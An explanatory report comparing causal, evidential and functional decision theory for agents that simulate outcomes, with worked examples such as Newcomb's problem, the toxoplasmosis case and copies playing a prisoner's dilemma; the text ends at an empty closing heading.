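# Causal and evidential projection in agents that simulate possible futures

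## What does an agent compute when it simulates the result of a choice?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. An agent is anything that chooses among options to pursue a goal, such as a person, a company or a chess program. One natural way to choose is by simulation, in which the agent lists its options, forecasts what would follow each one, scores the forecasts and takes the option that scores best. In this report, a *projection* is the forecast for a single option.

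An agent that simulates the result of a choice can compute what the action would cause (a causal projection) or what would be true if the agent chose it (an evidential projection). The evidential projection also takes into account facts that the action is evidence for but does not cause. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a way of procrastinating and may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad. A causal projection of looking at the pictures doesn't change the agent's estimate of the air quality, while an evidential projection makes bad air somewhat more likely.

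The causal and evidential projections agree for most everyday choices. They can differ when something the agent cannot see influences both its choice and the outcome. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus on which projection should guide the choice in such cases.

### The loop

A simulating agent needs a world model, a probability model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. In a chess program, the rules of the game supply most of this model. Many recent agents use a language model as the world model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes a common "propose–simulate–score" pattern in which the agent proposes several candidate actions, its world model forecasts what each would lead to, and the agent takes the action whose forecast scores highest. WebDreamer, a web-browsing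 agent in the survey, prompts a language model to simulate each candidate action, and its results get worse as the simulated future gets longer. *R-WoM* (2025) describes the same loop for agents that operate a computer. At each decision, the world model simulates each of m candidate actions for k steps, and a reward function estimates the value of each simulated trajectory.

A prompt to predict what happens after a given action does not specify whether the model should return a causal or an evidential projection. The difference rarely matters for a click on a web page, but it could matter a good deal in a negotiation, where the other side may have formed a view of the agent beforehand.

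The usual score is *expected utility*. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it, and averages these numbers, weighting each by its outcome's probability in the projection. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying and passing has utility 1, studying and failing −8, passing without studying 5, and failing without studying −2. The student reasons that she should not study, because whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied. Her mistake is to treat the exam result as a fixed fact that her choice cannot affect. She is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she does not, so the expected utilities are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying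 and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying. The weights have to vary with the option, and they do so here under both causal and evidential projection, as long as studying raises the chance of passing by causing it.

Leonard Savage's classical theory of expected utility assumes that the agent already has the right probability distribution P_a over outcomes for each action a, and that it chooses the action with the highest average utility. Everitt and colleagues call the underlying picture *dualistic*, meaning that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through its actions, and the environment contains no other information about the agent. This picture is accurate enough for a chess program, but not for an agent that is part of the world, whose traits other people can study and whose choices have causes that may also affect other things. Such an agent faces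 a *hidden state*, a fact it cannot observe that may influence both its action and the outcome, so it is no longer obvious what P_a should be.

### One step, written out

Everitt and colleagues describe a single decision with three variables. Let s be the hidden state, a the action and e the outcome (they call it the percept, since it is what the agent then observes). The agent's model is a joint probability distribution with three factors:

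P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The factors follow causal order. The hidden state s is set first, the agent then takes an action a with probabilities that depend on s, and the outcome e depends on both. P(s) is the agent's prior over the hidden state, and P(e | s, a) is the part of the world model that links states and actions to outcomes. The middle factor, P(a | s), is the *self-model*, which assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions.

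The formalism requires the agent's self-model to give every available action a probability above zero. Otherwise the agent could not work out what would be true if it took an action it was certain not to take, because conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. In the code that accompanies the paper, Leike and Everitt give another reason for keeping the self-model uncertain. An agent that knew which action it would take could choose a different one, which would make its knowledge false. They suggest reading P(a | s) as partial information about the agent, or as other agents' beliefs about it.

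To compute the evidential projection, the agent supposes that it has learned the fact "I choose a" and conditions everything on it:

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

The weight on each hidden state comes from Bayes' rule, P(s | a) = P(s) · P(a | s) / P(a), where P(a) = Σₛ P(s) · P(a | s) is the overall probability of the action. A hidden state gains weight if the action is more likely in that state than it is overall, and loses weight if the action is less likely.

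The causal projection needs another operation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed as part of his calculus of causes. Writing do(a) for "set the action to a from outside", one deletes from the joint distribution the factor that describes how the action normally comes about and puts a in its place everywhere else. Here the factor to delete is the self-model:

P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) · P(e | s, a)

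Summing over the hidden state then gives

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

Salamon's essay *Decision theory* describes the deletion as surgery on a diagram and illustrates it with a beach. The season influences whether a day is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week influence how many people come. To work out how many would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, one keeps the day at Wednesday, sets the weather to sunny, and ignores the arrow that runs from season to weather. Someone who *learned* that Wednesday was sunny would also conclude that it was more probably summer. Someone who *sets* it to sunny draws no conclusion about the season. (The essay goes on to consider surgery on the agent's inner workings, or on the output of its decision algorithm, in place of the action.)

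We draw roughly the same distinction in ordinary language. The textbook chapter uses the example of Nazi Germany building nuclear weapons in 1944. If we ask what would have happened if it *had* built them, we imagine history running on from that point, perhaps to an Axis victory. If we suppose that it *did* build them, we keep our knowledge that Hitler never used any and infer that something, such as sabotage, prevented him. Causal projection corresponds to the first way of supposing and evidential projection to the second.

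Set side by side, the two formulas are the same except for the weight on the hidden state, which is P(s | a) in one and P(s) in the other. What the action does in each hidden state is common ground. If V(s, a) stands for the expected utility of action a when the hidden state is s, the gap between the evidential and the causal value of an action is

Σₛ [P(s | a) − P(s)] · V(s, a)

The two values can differ only if the choice is evidence about a hidden state that affects how well the action turns out. If the action does not depend on the hidden state, P(a | s) equals P(a), so Bayes' rule returns the prior and the bracket is zero for every s. The bracket is also zero when the agent already knows the hidden state, because conditioning on the action cannot change a probability of 1. And if V(s, a) is the same in every hidden state, changing the weights does not change the action's value.

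Conditioning requires only the joint probabilities of actions and outcomes, while the do-operator also requires a causal diagram and therefore a decision about what to count as hidden state. Everitt and colleagues point out that one can average the hidden state out of any model, treating the remaining uncertainty as chance, without changing the observable probabilities. This leaves the evidential projection unchanged but makes the causal projection identical to it. Two modellers who agree on every observable frequency can therefore give an agent different causal projections. Everitt and colleagues leave open what general principle should determine how uncertainty is divided between hidden facts and chance.

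### Two theories of choice

Each projection yields a rule for choosing. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent should take the action with the highest Σₑ P(e | a) · u(e), where u(e) is the utility of outcome e. This is the action it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), it should take the action with the highest Σₑ P(e | do(a)) · u(e), which is the one with the best expected causal consequences. Both rules fit Savage's scheme, with P_a set to P(e | a) for EDT and to P(e | do(a)) for CDT.

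The causal rule has several other formulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the probabilities of conditionals ("if I were to do this, that would happen") in 1978, while Brian Skyrms averaged over everything the agent cannot influence, as the formula above does with s. These formulations yield the same recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions. Gibbard and Harper also distinguished two kinds of expected utility, one measuring how welcome the news of an act would be and the other how well the act serves the agent's goals.

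Supporters of EDT want to avoid relying on causation partly because, as the textbook chapter notes, it has no agreed definition, whereas conditional probability has an exact one. Another reason is that EDT ranks acts by how desirable they are to the agent, all things considered, while CDT sometimes requires the agent to choose an act that is less desirable in this sense. Causal theorists reply that an agent acts to bring about good outcomes, which is different from receiving good news.

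### The toxoplasmosis problem

In the first of the two standard test cases, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten, and the agent must decide whether to pet it. Petting is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected people pet kittens more often. This retells the older *smoking lesion* problem, in which a genetic lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Everitt and colleagues prefer the parasite because everyone knows that smoking does cause cancer. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) observes that statisticians call this structure confounding, where a common cause produces an association between two things even if neither affects the other.

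Half of all agents have the parasite. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to utility and the illness subtracts 10, so an infected agent gets −9 if it pets the kitten and −10 if it refrains, while a healthy agent gets 1 if it pets the kitten and 0 if it refrains.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of infection given petting is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The probability given refraining is 0.2. The causal projection leaves the probability at 0.5 for both options.

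| Projection and option | Weight on infection | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, pet | 0.8 | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 | −7 |
| Evidential, refrain | 0.2 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 | −2 |
| Causal, pet | 0.5 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 | −4 |
| Causal, refrain | 0.5 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 | −5 |

An agent following EDT leaves the kitten alone, and an agent following CDT pets it. The causal value of petting is 1 unit higher than that of refraining because petting is pleasant. The evidential value of petting includes the same pleasure, but the probability of an illness worth −10 is 0.6 higher given petting than given refraining. This subtracts 6 units, so the evidential value of petting is 5 units lower than that of refraining.

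The two rules can lead to different choices even when the correlation is much weaker. They do so when the probability of infection is more than 0.1 higher among agents that pet than among those that refrain, since 0.1 × 10 equals the pleasure of petting. If half the agents are infected, this happens when infected agents pet slightly more than 55 per cent of the time and healthy ones slightly less than 45 per cent.

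Most people who encounter this case side with CDT or are at least drawn to it. The textbook chapter uses the smoking version with the same utilities and gets the same −7 and −2. It questions the point of making one's life worse to suppress evidence of a condition one either has or lacks. Defenders of EDT mostly dispute the probabilities, arguing that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more from acting on it.

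### Newcomb's problem

Many people lean the other way on the second test case, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing.

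The hidden state is the content of the opaque box, full or empty. Suppose that each is equally likely beforehand and that the predictor errs at a rate ε, so that an agent facing a full box takes one box with probability 1 − ε, and an agent facing an empty box takes both with probability 1 − ε. With an even prior, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1 − ε that the box is full given one-boxing, and of ε given two-boxing. The evidential values are

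one-boxing: (1 − ε) × 1,000,000

two-boxing: (1 − ε) × 1,000 + ε × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + ε × 1,000,000

At an error rate of 1 per cent, the evidential values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The causal projection uses the same probability of a full box, here one half, for both options. This gives 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $500,000 for one-boxing and 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = $501,000 for two-boxing. EDT therefore favours one-boxing by $979,000, while CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. Changing the prior probability of a full box changes both causal values by the same amount, so the difference remains $1,000. If that probability were 0.9, for example, the values would be $900,000 and $901,000.

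How good must the predictor be before the two theories disagree? Setting the evidential values equal gives 1,000,000 − 1,000,000ε = 1,000 + 1,000,000ε, hence ε = 999,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.4995, at which point both options are worth $500,500. A predictor that is right 50.05 per cent of the time is at the threshold, and anything better makes EDT recommend one-boxing. (The published appendix prints this threshold as 49.95, and it gives the causal value of two-boxing as 500,500 where Leike and Everitt's code correctly returns 501,000.)

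The low threshold is relevant to the common complaint that the problem is science fiction. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, as saying that no real person has faced or ever will face such a situation. Everitt and colleagues answer that the structure is fairly common, because it requires only that an action be evidence about some state it does not cause. They mention employers who judge the trustworthiness of their staff and parents who guess at their children's intentions. An AI system whose source code others can read would be even easier to predict. Neal argues that one could build a predictor today that is accurate enough for the theories to recommend different choices, using only ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose. He maintains that taking both boxes is plainly the right choice in that setting.

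He specifies several conditions that the phrase "a reliable predictor" leaves out. The predictor cannot see the future, and the participant must have ample time to think after the boxes are filled, because earlier thinking might causally affect the prediction. The predictor must be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. Overall accuracy is not enough, because if 99 per cent of people take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 99 per cent of the time, but its forecasts carry no information about any particular chooser. Finally, the participant's private knowledge should not change her confidence, given her choice, that the predictor is right. A participant who has reason to think she is unusually hard to predict would have to use a different ε.

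Neal defines accuracy as the probability of the prediction given the choice, whereas the model above uses the probability of the choice given the content of the box. The two are equal if the prior is even. If the prior on a full box is 0.9 and the error is still 1 per cent, the probability that the box is full given two-boxing rises from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent, and the evidential value of two-boxing rises from $11,000 to roughly $84,000. One-boxing still has a much higher value under EDT.

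The argument for one-boxing is based on past results. Nearly everyone who took one box left with $1 million and nearly everyone who took both left with $1,000, so a chooser who wants money would rather be in the first group. The argument for two-boxing is that the opaque box's content is already settled, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it holds. The textbook chapter adds a friend who has seen inside the box and has agreed to signal which choice is better for the agent. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows her advice without receiving it, and it seems perverse to act against the advice of a better-informed friend.

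### Accuracy and payoff

People in this debate tend to confuse whether a projection is accurate with whether an agent does well by basing its choice on it.

The evidential and causal projections predict different quantities, and each can be accurate. In a population of 1,000 agents who behave exactly as the toxoplasmosis model describes, 500 pet the kitten, and 400 of those are infected. Average utility is −7 among the agents who pet the kitten and −2 among the 500 who refrain, as the evidential projection predicts. If an experimenter instead decides by coin toss who pets the kitten, infection rates differ between the groups only by chance, and the averages become −4 and −5, as the causal projection predicts. Sjölander makes the same distinction in statistical terms, where the first comparison measures an association between agents who in fact act differently and the second measures a causal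 effect. He also distinguishes both quantities from the agent's *opinion* of them, since an agent can follow EDT or CDT faithfully and still have its probabilities wrong.

An experiment in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) measured both forecast accuracy and payoff in a setting without any predictor. An agent planned moves in Diplomacy, a board game in which several players issue orders at the same time, using a language model as its simulator. The experimenters then replayed its orders in the real game engine. When the language model did not receive the other players' moves, the simulation overestimated how well the agent's plans would do in the engine. Choosing among more candidate actions gained the agent more territory when the model received everyone's moves, but almost none when it did not. Poor forecasts therefore went with poor payoffs in this setting,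 as one would expect.

A choice depends only on how the options rank, so errors in their computed values don't always change it. An agent that wrongly believes that 90 per cent of people have the parasite computes causal values of −8 for petting the kitten and −9 for refraining. Both values are very inaccurate, but the agent still pets the kitten, as it would with the correct prior.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether the agent wins, meaning that it gets the most utility. They judge that one-boxing wins in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers end up richer, and that petting wins in the toxoplasmosis problem, because it yields more utility. Each theory therefore recommends the losing action in one case, and they conclude that neither can be the final answer. But the two verdicts rest on different comparisons. If we compare the groups of agents who choose each action,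 those who refrain from petting do better than those who pet (−2 versus −7), so refraining should count as winning. If we instead hold the hidden state fixed and vary the action, petting wins, but so does two-boxing.

Causal decision theorists emphasize the second comparison. In stating their reply, the textbook chapter notes that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but it does not follow that buying the expensive ticket makes anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky in the options they had, because they chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 while the two-boxers chose between nothing and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a harsher form of this defence, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

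Sjölander objects that writers on both sides claim that one theory outperforms another without saying what performing well means. He proposes imagining an intervention that makes a whole population follow a decision theory, through education for instance, and asking how the population then fares. By this measure, petting the kitten is better, because teaching people decision theory doesn't change who has the parasite. A population that always pets averages −4 and one that always refrains averages −5. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on when the education happens. If it happens after the predictor has filled the boxes, a population of one-boxers averages $500,000 and a population of two-boxers $501,000. If it happens before, and the predictor keeps its 1 per cent error rate, the one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000.

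## What is the effect of deciding, as distinct from the effect of the action?

Timing matters in Sjölander's example because education changes how people are inclined to choose, and a predictor can detect this before anyone acts. So far, the symbol a has stood for both the agent's decision and the act that carries it out. These are separate events, and the decision usually comes first. A card player who decides to bluff may blush before she bets. A company that decides to close a factory runs down its stock weeks in advance, and staff who notice may leave before the closure. The decision causes these effects without the action, since the card player would have blushed even if a fire alarm had ended the game before her bet.

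An agent can forecast the effects of deciding with an ordinary causal projection. It gives the decision its own node D in the causal diagram, with one arrow to the action A and others to the decision's other effects, such as a blush or preparations. It then computes P(outcome | do(D = d)) instead of P(outcome | do(A = a)). The forecast now includes effects that the decision has apart from the action, but the agent still isn't treating its choice as evidence.

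*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) retells a case from Derek Parfit in which the whole benefit comes from the decision. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Suppose she will do in the city whatever she decides in the desert. If she decides to pay, her expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. If she decides to promise but not pay, it is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. The payment gains her nothing, because she is already safe when she makes it.

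An agent that reconsiders in the city therefore has no reason left to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares note that followers of both CDT and EDT would refuse at that point. If they foresee this in the desert, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. An agent can benefit from a decision in this way only if it can count on sticking to it.

Newcomb's problem is harder because the predictor fills the boxes before the agent makes its final decision. Neal requires that the agent have ample time to think after the boxes are filled, so he rejects a proposal to build the predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. With such a device, the prediction would be a physical effect of a decision already under way, much like the card player's blush.

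### Where to intervene

An agent that uses the do-operator must choose which node to set. In *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon describes three candidates: the agent's action, its "innards" and the output of the algorithm it runs. Readers who discussed the essay joined these in a chain, in which the algorithm's output determines what the innards do and the innards produce the action. An agent that intervenes further up this chain allows more of the world to vary with its choice.

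An agent that sets its *action* cuts every arrow into the action node. The action's effects can then vary, but everything else keeps its prior probability, including the state of the agent's brain and any prediction someone has made from that state. Salamon points out that such an agent must treat its action as uncorrelated with everything except the action's effects.

The *innards* are the physical circuitry between the agent's senses and its movements. When an agent sets these, it lets the action vary along with every other physical effect of the circuitry, such as a facial expression or the reading on a brain scanner. It holds fixed the causes of the circuitry, such as genes or upbringing, and their other effects. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example of why an agent might need this level of detail. Some actions take more computation to work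 out than others, and that computation might overheat the computer. A model that represents the action as a single basic event may leave out the heat.

The *algorithm's output* is a mathematical fact, like the answer to a sum. When an agent sets this output, all the processes that run the same algorithm vary together, such as its own circuits, a simulation on a predictor's computer, and another machine with the same program, even if they don't physically affect one another. Salamon takes this option from Eliezer Yudkowsky's "timeless" decision theory, an earlier relative of functional decision theory.

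An agent can also *condition* on its choice, without intervening or cutting any arrows. It then revises its beliefs about the causes and effects of the choice, and about the other effects of those causes. The probability of a fact stays the same only if the choice carries no information about it. This is the only one of the four operations that gives an evidential projection.

In the hidden-state formula from the previous section, the four operations differ only in the weight they put on s:

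| What the agent does | Weight on hidden state s |
|---|---|
| Sets the action | P(s) |
| Sets the innards | P(s \| do(innards that produce a)) |
| Sets the algorithm's output | P(s \| do(output = a)) |
| Conditions on the choice | P(s \| a) |

### Three cases that tell the four apart

In each of the following cases, the agent can take or leave a sure $1,000, and something outside its control determines whether it also gets $1,000,000. The agent gets the million with probability 0.99 if it leaves the thousand and 0.01 if it takes it.

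In the brain scan version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor scans the agent's brain and works out from the scan what the agent will choose.

*The birthmark.* A gene influences how the brain develops, which makes its carriers likely to take one box, and it also produces a birthmark. The predictor looks only for the birthmark and fills the opaque box if it is there. The agent has not seen whether she has one. (The case adapts a reader's comment on Salamon's essay, in which the predictor looks at the colour of a dot on the agent's forehead.)

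Two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma on separate computers. They don't communicate, and nobody examines either of them. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A hardware fault makes the copies choose differently 1 per cent of the time. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that a dilemma of this kind is a Newcomb problem, because running a replica of someone is one way of predicting her. Here, a copy that cooperates gives up $1,000, and it gets the $1,000,000 only if the other copy also cooperates.

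The values are the same as those worked out earlier for Newcomb's problem. If the agent holds the probability of the million fixed at some value p, taking the thousand gains it $1,000, so it takes the thousand. If the agent lets the probability vary with its choice, leaving the thousand is worth $990,000 and taking it is worth $11,000, so the agent leaves the thousand.

| What the agent does | Brain scan | Birthmark | Unscanned copy |
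|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the action | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Sets the innards | One box | Two boxes | Defect |
| Sets the algorithm's output | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Conditions on the choice | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With the brain scan, the action does not cause the prediction, so an agent that sets its action holds p fixed and takes both boxes. But the scanner's reading is a physical effect of the brain, so an agent that sets its innards lets the reading and the prediction vary, and takes one box. An agent that sets its algorithm's output also takes one box, because the brain runs the algorithm and the scanner reads the brain. So does an agent that conditions on its choice, because the choice is evidence of what the scanner found.

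In the birthmark case, an agent that sets its innards cuts the arrow from the gene to the brain. The birthmark is not an effect of the brain, so p stays fixed and the agent takes both boxes. It also takes both boxes if it sets its algorithm's output, since neither the gene nor the birthmark runs the algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with calculators. Working calculators in Paris and Tokyo must give the same answer to the same sum, but if both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink. An agent that conditions on its choice does not make this distinction. Taking one box is evidence of the gene and hence of the birthmark, so the agent expects $990,000 from one box, as it does with the scanner.

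That evidential verdict depends on the choice being informative. In the reader's original version, a red dot marks a mental dysfunction that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and everyone without the dysfunction has taken both boxes. An agent that notices it is weighing the options could infer that its dot is blue. It would then expect an empty box whatever it chose, so it would take both boxes even if it conditioned on its choice.

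With the unscanned copy, neither the agent's action nor its innards physically affect the other computer. The two machines are alike because someone loaded the same program onto both. An agent that sets its innards cuts their link to that shared origin, so it defects. Salamon concludes that such an agent cooperates only if having the right innards would physically cause the other player to cooperate. An agent that sets its algorithm's output cooperates because it changes what both machines compute. An agent that conditions on its choice also cooperates, because that choice is very good evidence of what its copy will choose.

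### When are the innards set?

The verdicts for innards depend on timing, because the scanner read the agent's brain before she deliberated and her brain has changed since. If she sets only its present state, the earlier reading stays fixed and she should take both boxes. She should take one box only if the node represents something lasting that was already there at the time of the scan.

Wolfgang Spohn, as Neal reports him, thinks the participant in Newcomb's problem has already made her choice before the prediction, even if she has never considered the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view she already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. His objection is strong if the predictor has only a rough measure of her character, but weaker if the scan is detailed enough to work out how her reconsideration would end.

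Copying raises the same issue. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that follows CDT and can rewrite its own code. Before someone copies it, it has a causal reason to make itself cooperate, since the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, its utilities are the same, but a change to its code affects only itself, so it no longer has that reason.

Neal also gives an argument for one-boxing in which the agent sets only its action. He thinks that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If anything that works like a conscious mind is one, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious too. A participant could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and if she were the simulation, her choice would cause the prediction. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the original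 participant to have the money. The expected causal gain from taking one box instead of both is then 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, without any appeal to evidence or to the logical output of an algorithm.

### Functional decision theory

Setting the action is CDT, and conditioning on the choice is EDT. Setting the algorithm's output is the core of *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent that follows FDT regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. In symbols, it takes the action a that maximizes

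E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here V is the utility of the outcome, P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. The node FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out. This self-reference is harmless, because the agent can have a node for the answer before it knows the answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term *subjunctive dependence* for the relation between this function and everything whose behaviour varies with its output. Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies a calculator's display depends on the calculator causally, and so also subjunctively. Two distant calculators working on the same sum both depend on the sum, although neither causes the other's answer. If the action correlates with other things only because it causes them, all three theories assign it the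 same expected utility.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares the theories by how much the imagined world differs from the actual one when an agent considers an option. The difference is large under EDT, as small as possible under CDT, and in between under FDT. This matches the table, where FDT differs from CDT in two of the three cases and from EDT in one.

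### Mechanised causal graphs

An agent that sets its own internal workings follows none of these three theories. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides a notation that can represent such an agent. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the decision D, the prediction P and the utility U, with arrows from D and P to U. A *mechanised* graph adds a node for the mechanism that determines the value of each. For the decision, this node is the agent's decision rule, R. An arrow runs from R to the mechanism behind the prediction, because how the predictor forecasts depends on how the agent decides.

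In this graph, the three theories are three operations:

- CDT computes E[U | do(D = d), observations]. Setting D cuts the arrow from R to D, so D carries no information about the prediction.
- EDT computes E[U | D = d, observations]. The agent infers its rule from its decision, the predictor's mechanism from the rule, and the prediction from the mechanism.
- FDT computes E[U | do(R = r)]. Changing the rule affects utility both through the decision and through the prediction.

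MacDermott and colleagues show that setting R can mean setting the innards or setting the algorithm's output, depending on what one means by changing a rule. Suppose that two agents share source code, which a compiler turns into a working policy for each. If someone alters the compiled result in one agent only, the other agent's policy stays the same, and the graph shows the shared code as a common cause of both policies. If the code instead compiles differently wherever anyone compiles it, the graph needs an arrow from one agent's rule to the other's. The first graph is physically causal and matches Salamon's innards, while the second, which MacDermott and colleagues call *logical-causal*, matches her algorithm output. An agent that sets R defects against its copy in the physical graph and cooperates in the logical one.

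The formulas also differ in whether the agent conditions on what it has observed. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in one of them only if it forecasts that the agent will take just that box on seeing the money there. An agent that follows CDT or EDT and sees the million takes both boxes, because it already knows what they contain. The predictor expects this, so such agents average $11,000. An agent that sets its rule without conditioning on what it sees takes one box, and averages 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues call this property *updatelessness*. Updatelessness does not require the logical kind of causation, and they call a theory that sets the rule in a physical graph "updateless CDT". An agent that follows this theory takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and defects against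 a copy of itself.

The rule node also removes a paradox from the transparent version. An agent could resolve to take one box only if the million is missing, and so falsify any forecast of its choice. If the forecast and the decision depend on each other, the graph contains a loop. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by making the forecast depend on the rule rather than the decision. The predictor then forecasts what the agent would do if it saw a full box, which has a definite answer even if the agent never sees one.

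They also ask how an agent could learn the probabilities that each theory needs. As in the kitten example, an agent can learn the probabilities for EDT by observing similar agents, but those for CDT require an experimenter to assign actions at random. Here, the predictor must also be unable to foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the experimenter randomly assigns whole decision rules. Nobody has described an experiment that would supply the probabilities for FDT, because no experimenter can make an algorithm return a different answer everywhere at once.

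### Supposing the impossible

The missing experiment reflects a deeper difficulty. If an algorithm is deterministic, logic determines its output on a given input. If it returns "one box", then a world in which it returns "two boxes" on that input is contradictory, like a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call a supposition of this kind a *counterpossible*, and an agent that follows FDT has to make one for nearly every option it rejects.

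It is hard to decide what else would be different if the agent's algorithm returned a different output. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, would 6288 + 1049 be 7338? Similarly, if the algorithm returned "two boxes", an exact copy would presumably return it too. It is less clear what a program would return if it differed by one irrelevant line, or if another team wrote it and it reached the same conclusions by different steps. The expected utilities depend on the answers. In the discussion of *Decision theory*, one reader objected that there may be no way to find out whether two programs give the same results for the same inputs, which would leave "the same algorithm" without a usable meaning.

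In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett uses the difficulty to argue that FDT could recommend anything. Suppose that action a leads to an outcome worth 10 and action b to one worth 5, and that the algorithm returns a. To evaluate b, the agent supposes that the algorithm returns b, which contradicts the fact that it returns a. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including that b leads to an outcome worth 20. The agent should therefore choose b.

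This argument assumes that anything provable from a statement about the output depends on the output. Barnett offers this definition of dependence because Yudkowsky and Soares do not give one. Their formula avoids the explosion because the agent receives the graph G as an input and changes only what G marks as dependent, but someone must first construct G. Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has done the same for logical dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Soares and Fallenstein had already reported that it was unclear how to represent logical relations in a graph, or how a change to one node should spread to the others.

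Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory. An agent needs only a small part of this ability, enough to answer questions such as how a given predictor's forecast would change. The comparison is imperfect because a mathematician who assumes something false may be hoping to derive an absurdity, which would refute the assumption. An agent comparing its options has to stop before it reaches the absurdity, and it needs a principle for deciding where.

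Barnett proposes that the agent should instead imagine being an agent with a different policy. That supposition is false but not contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea and found that it brought the problem back, because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual decision function, and the agent must still imagine that everyone who predicts that function predicts something else. Barnett answers that in the dilemma between copies, the other player uses the same decision function as the agent, whichever function that is. On this reading the agent should cooperate. But MacDermott and colleagues find that choosing a policy is not enough to produce cooperation in a purely physical graph, because the agent's policy does not cause its copy's. To get Barnett's verdict, the node must represent something both policies depend on.

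MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by conditioning on one's decision rule and intervening on nothing. This "updateless EDT" needs only observed frequencies, so it requires no impossible suppositions. It gives the same verdicts as FDT in both versions of Newcomb's problem and in the dilemma between copies, and they think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They expect the two to differ only on problems such as the smoking lesion, which many philosophers consider poorly defined. The birthmark case has the same structure as the smoking lesion. If a rule of taking one box is evidence of the gene, an agent that conditions on its rule will forgo $1,000 because of a mark that its choice cannot affect.

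## When does treating its own choice as evidence mislead an agent?

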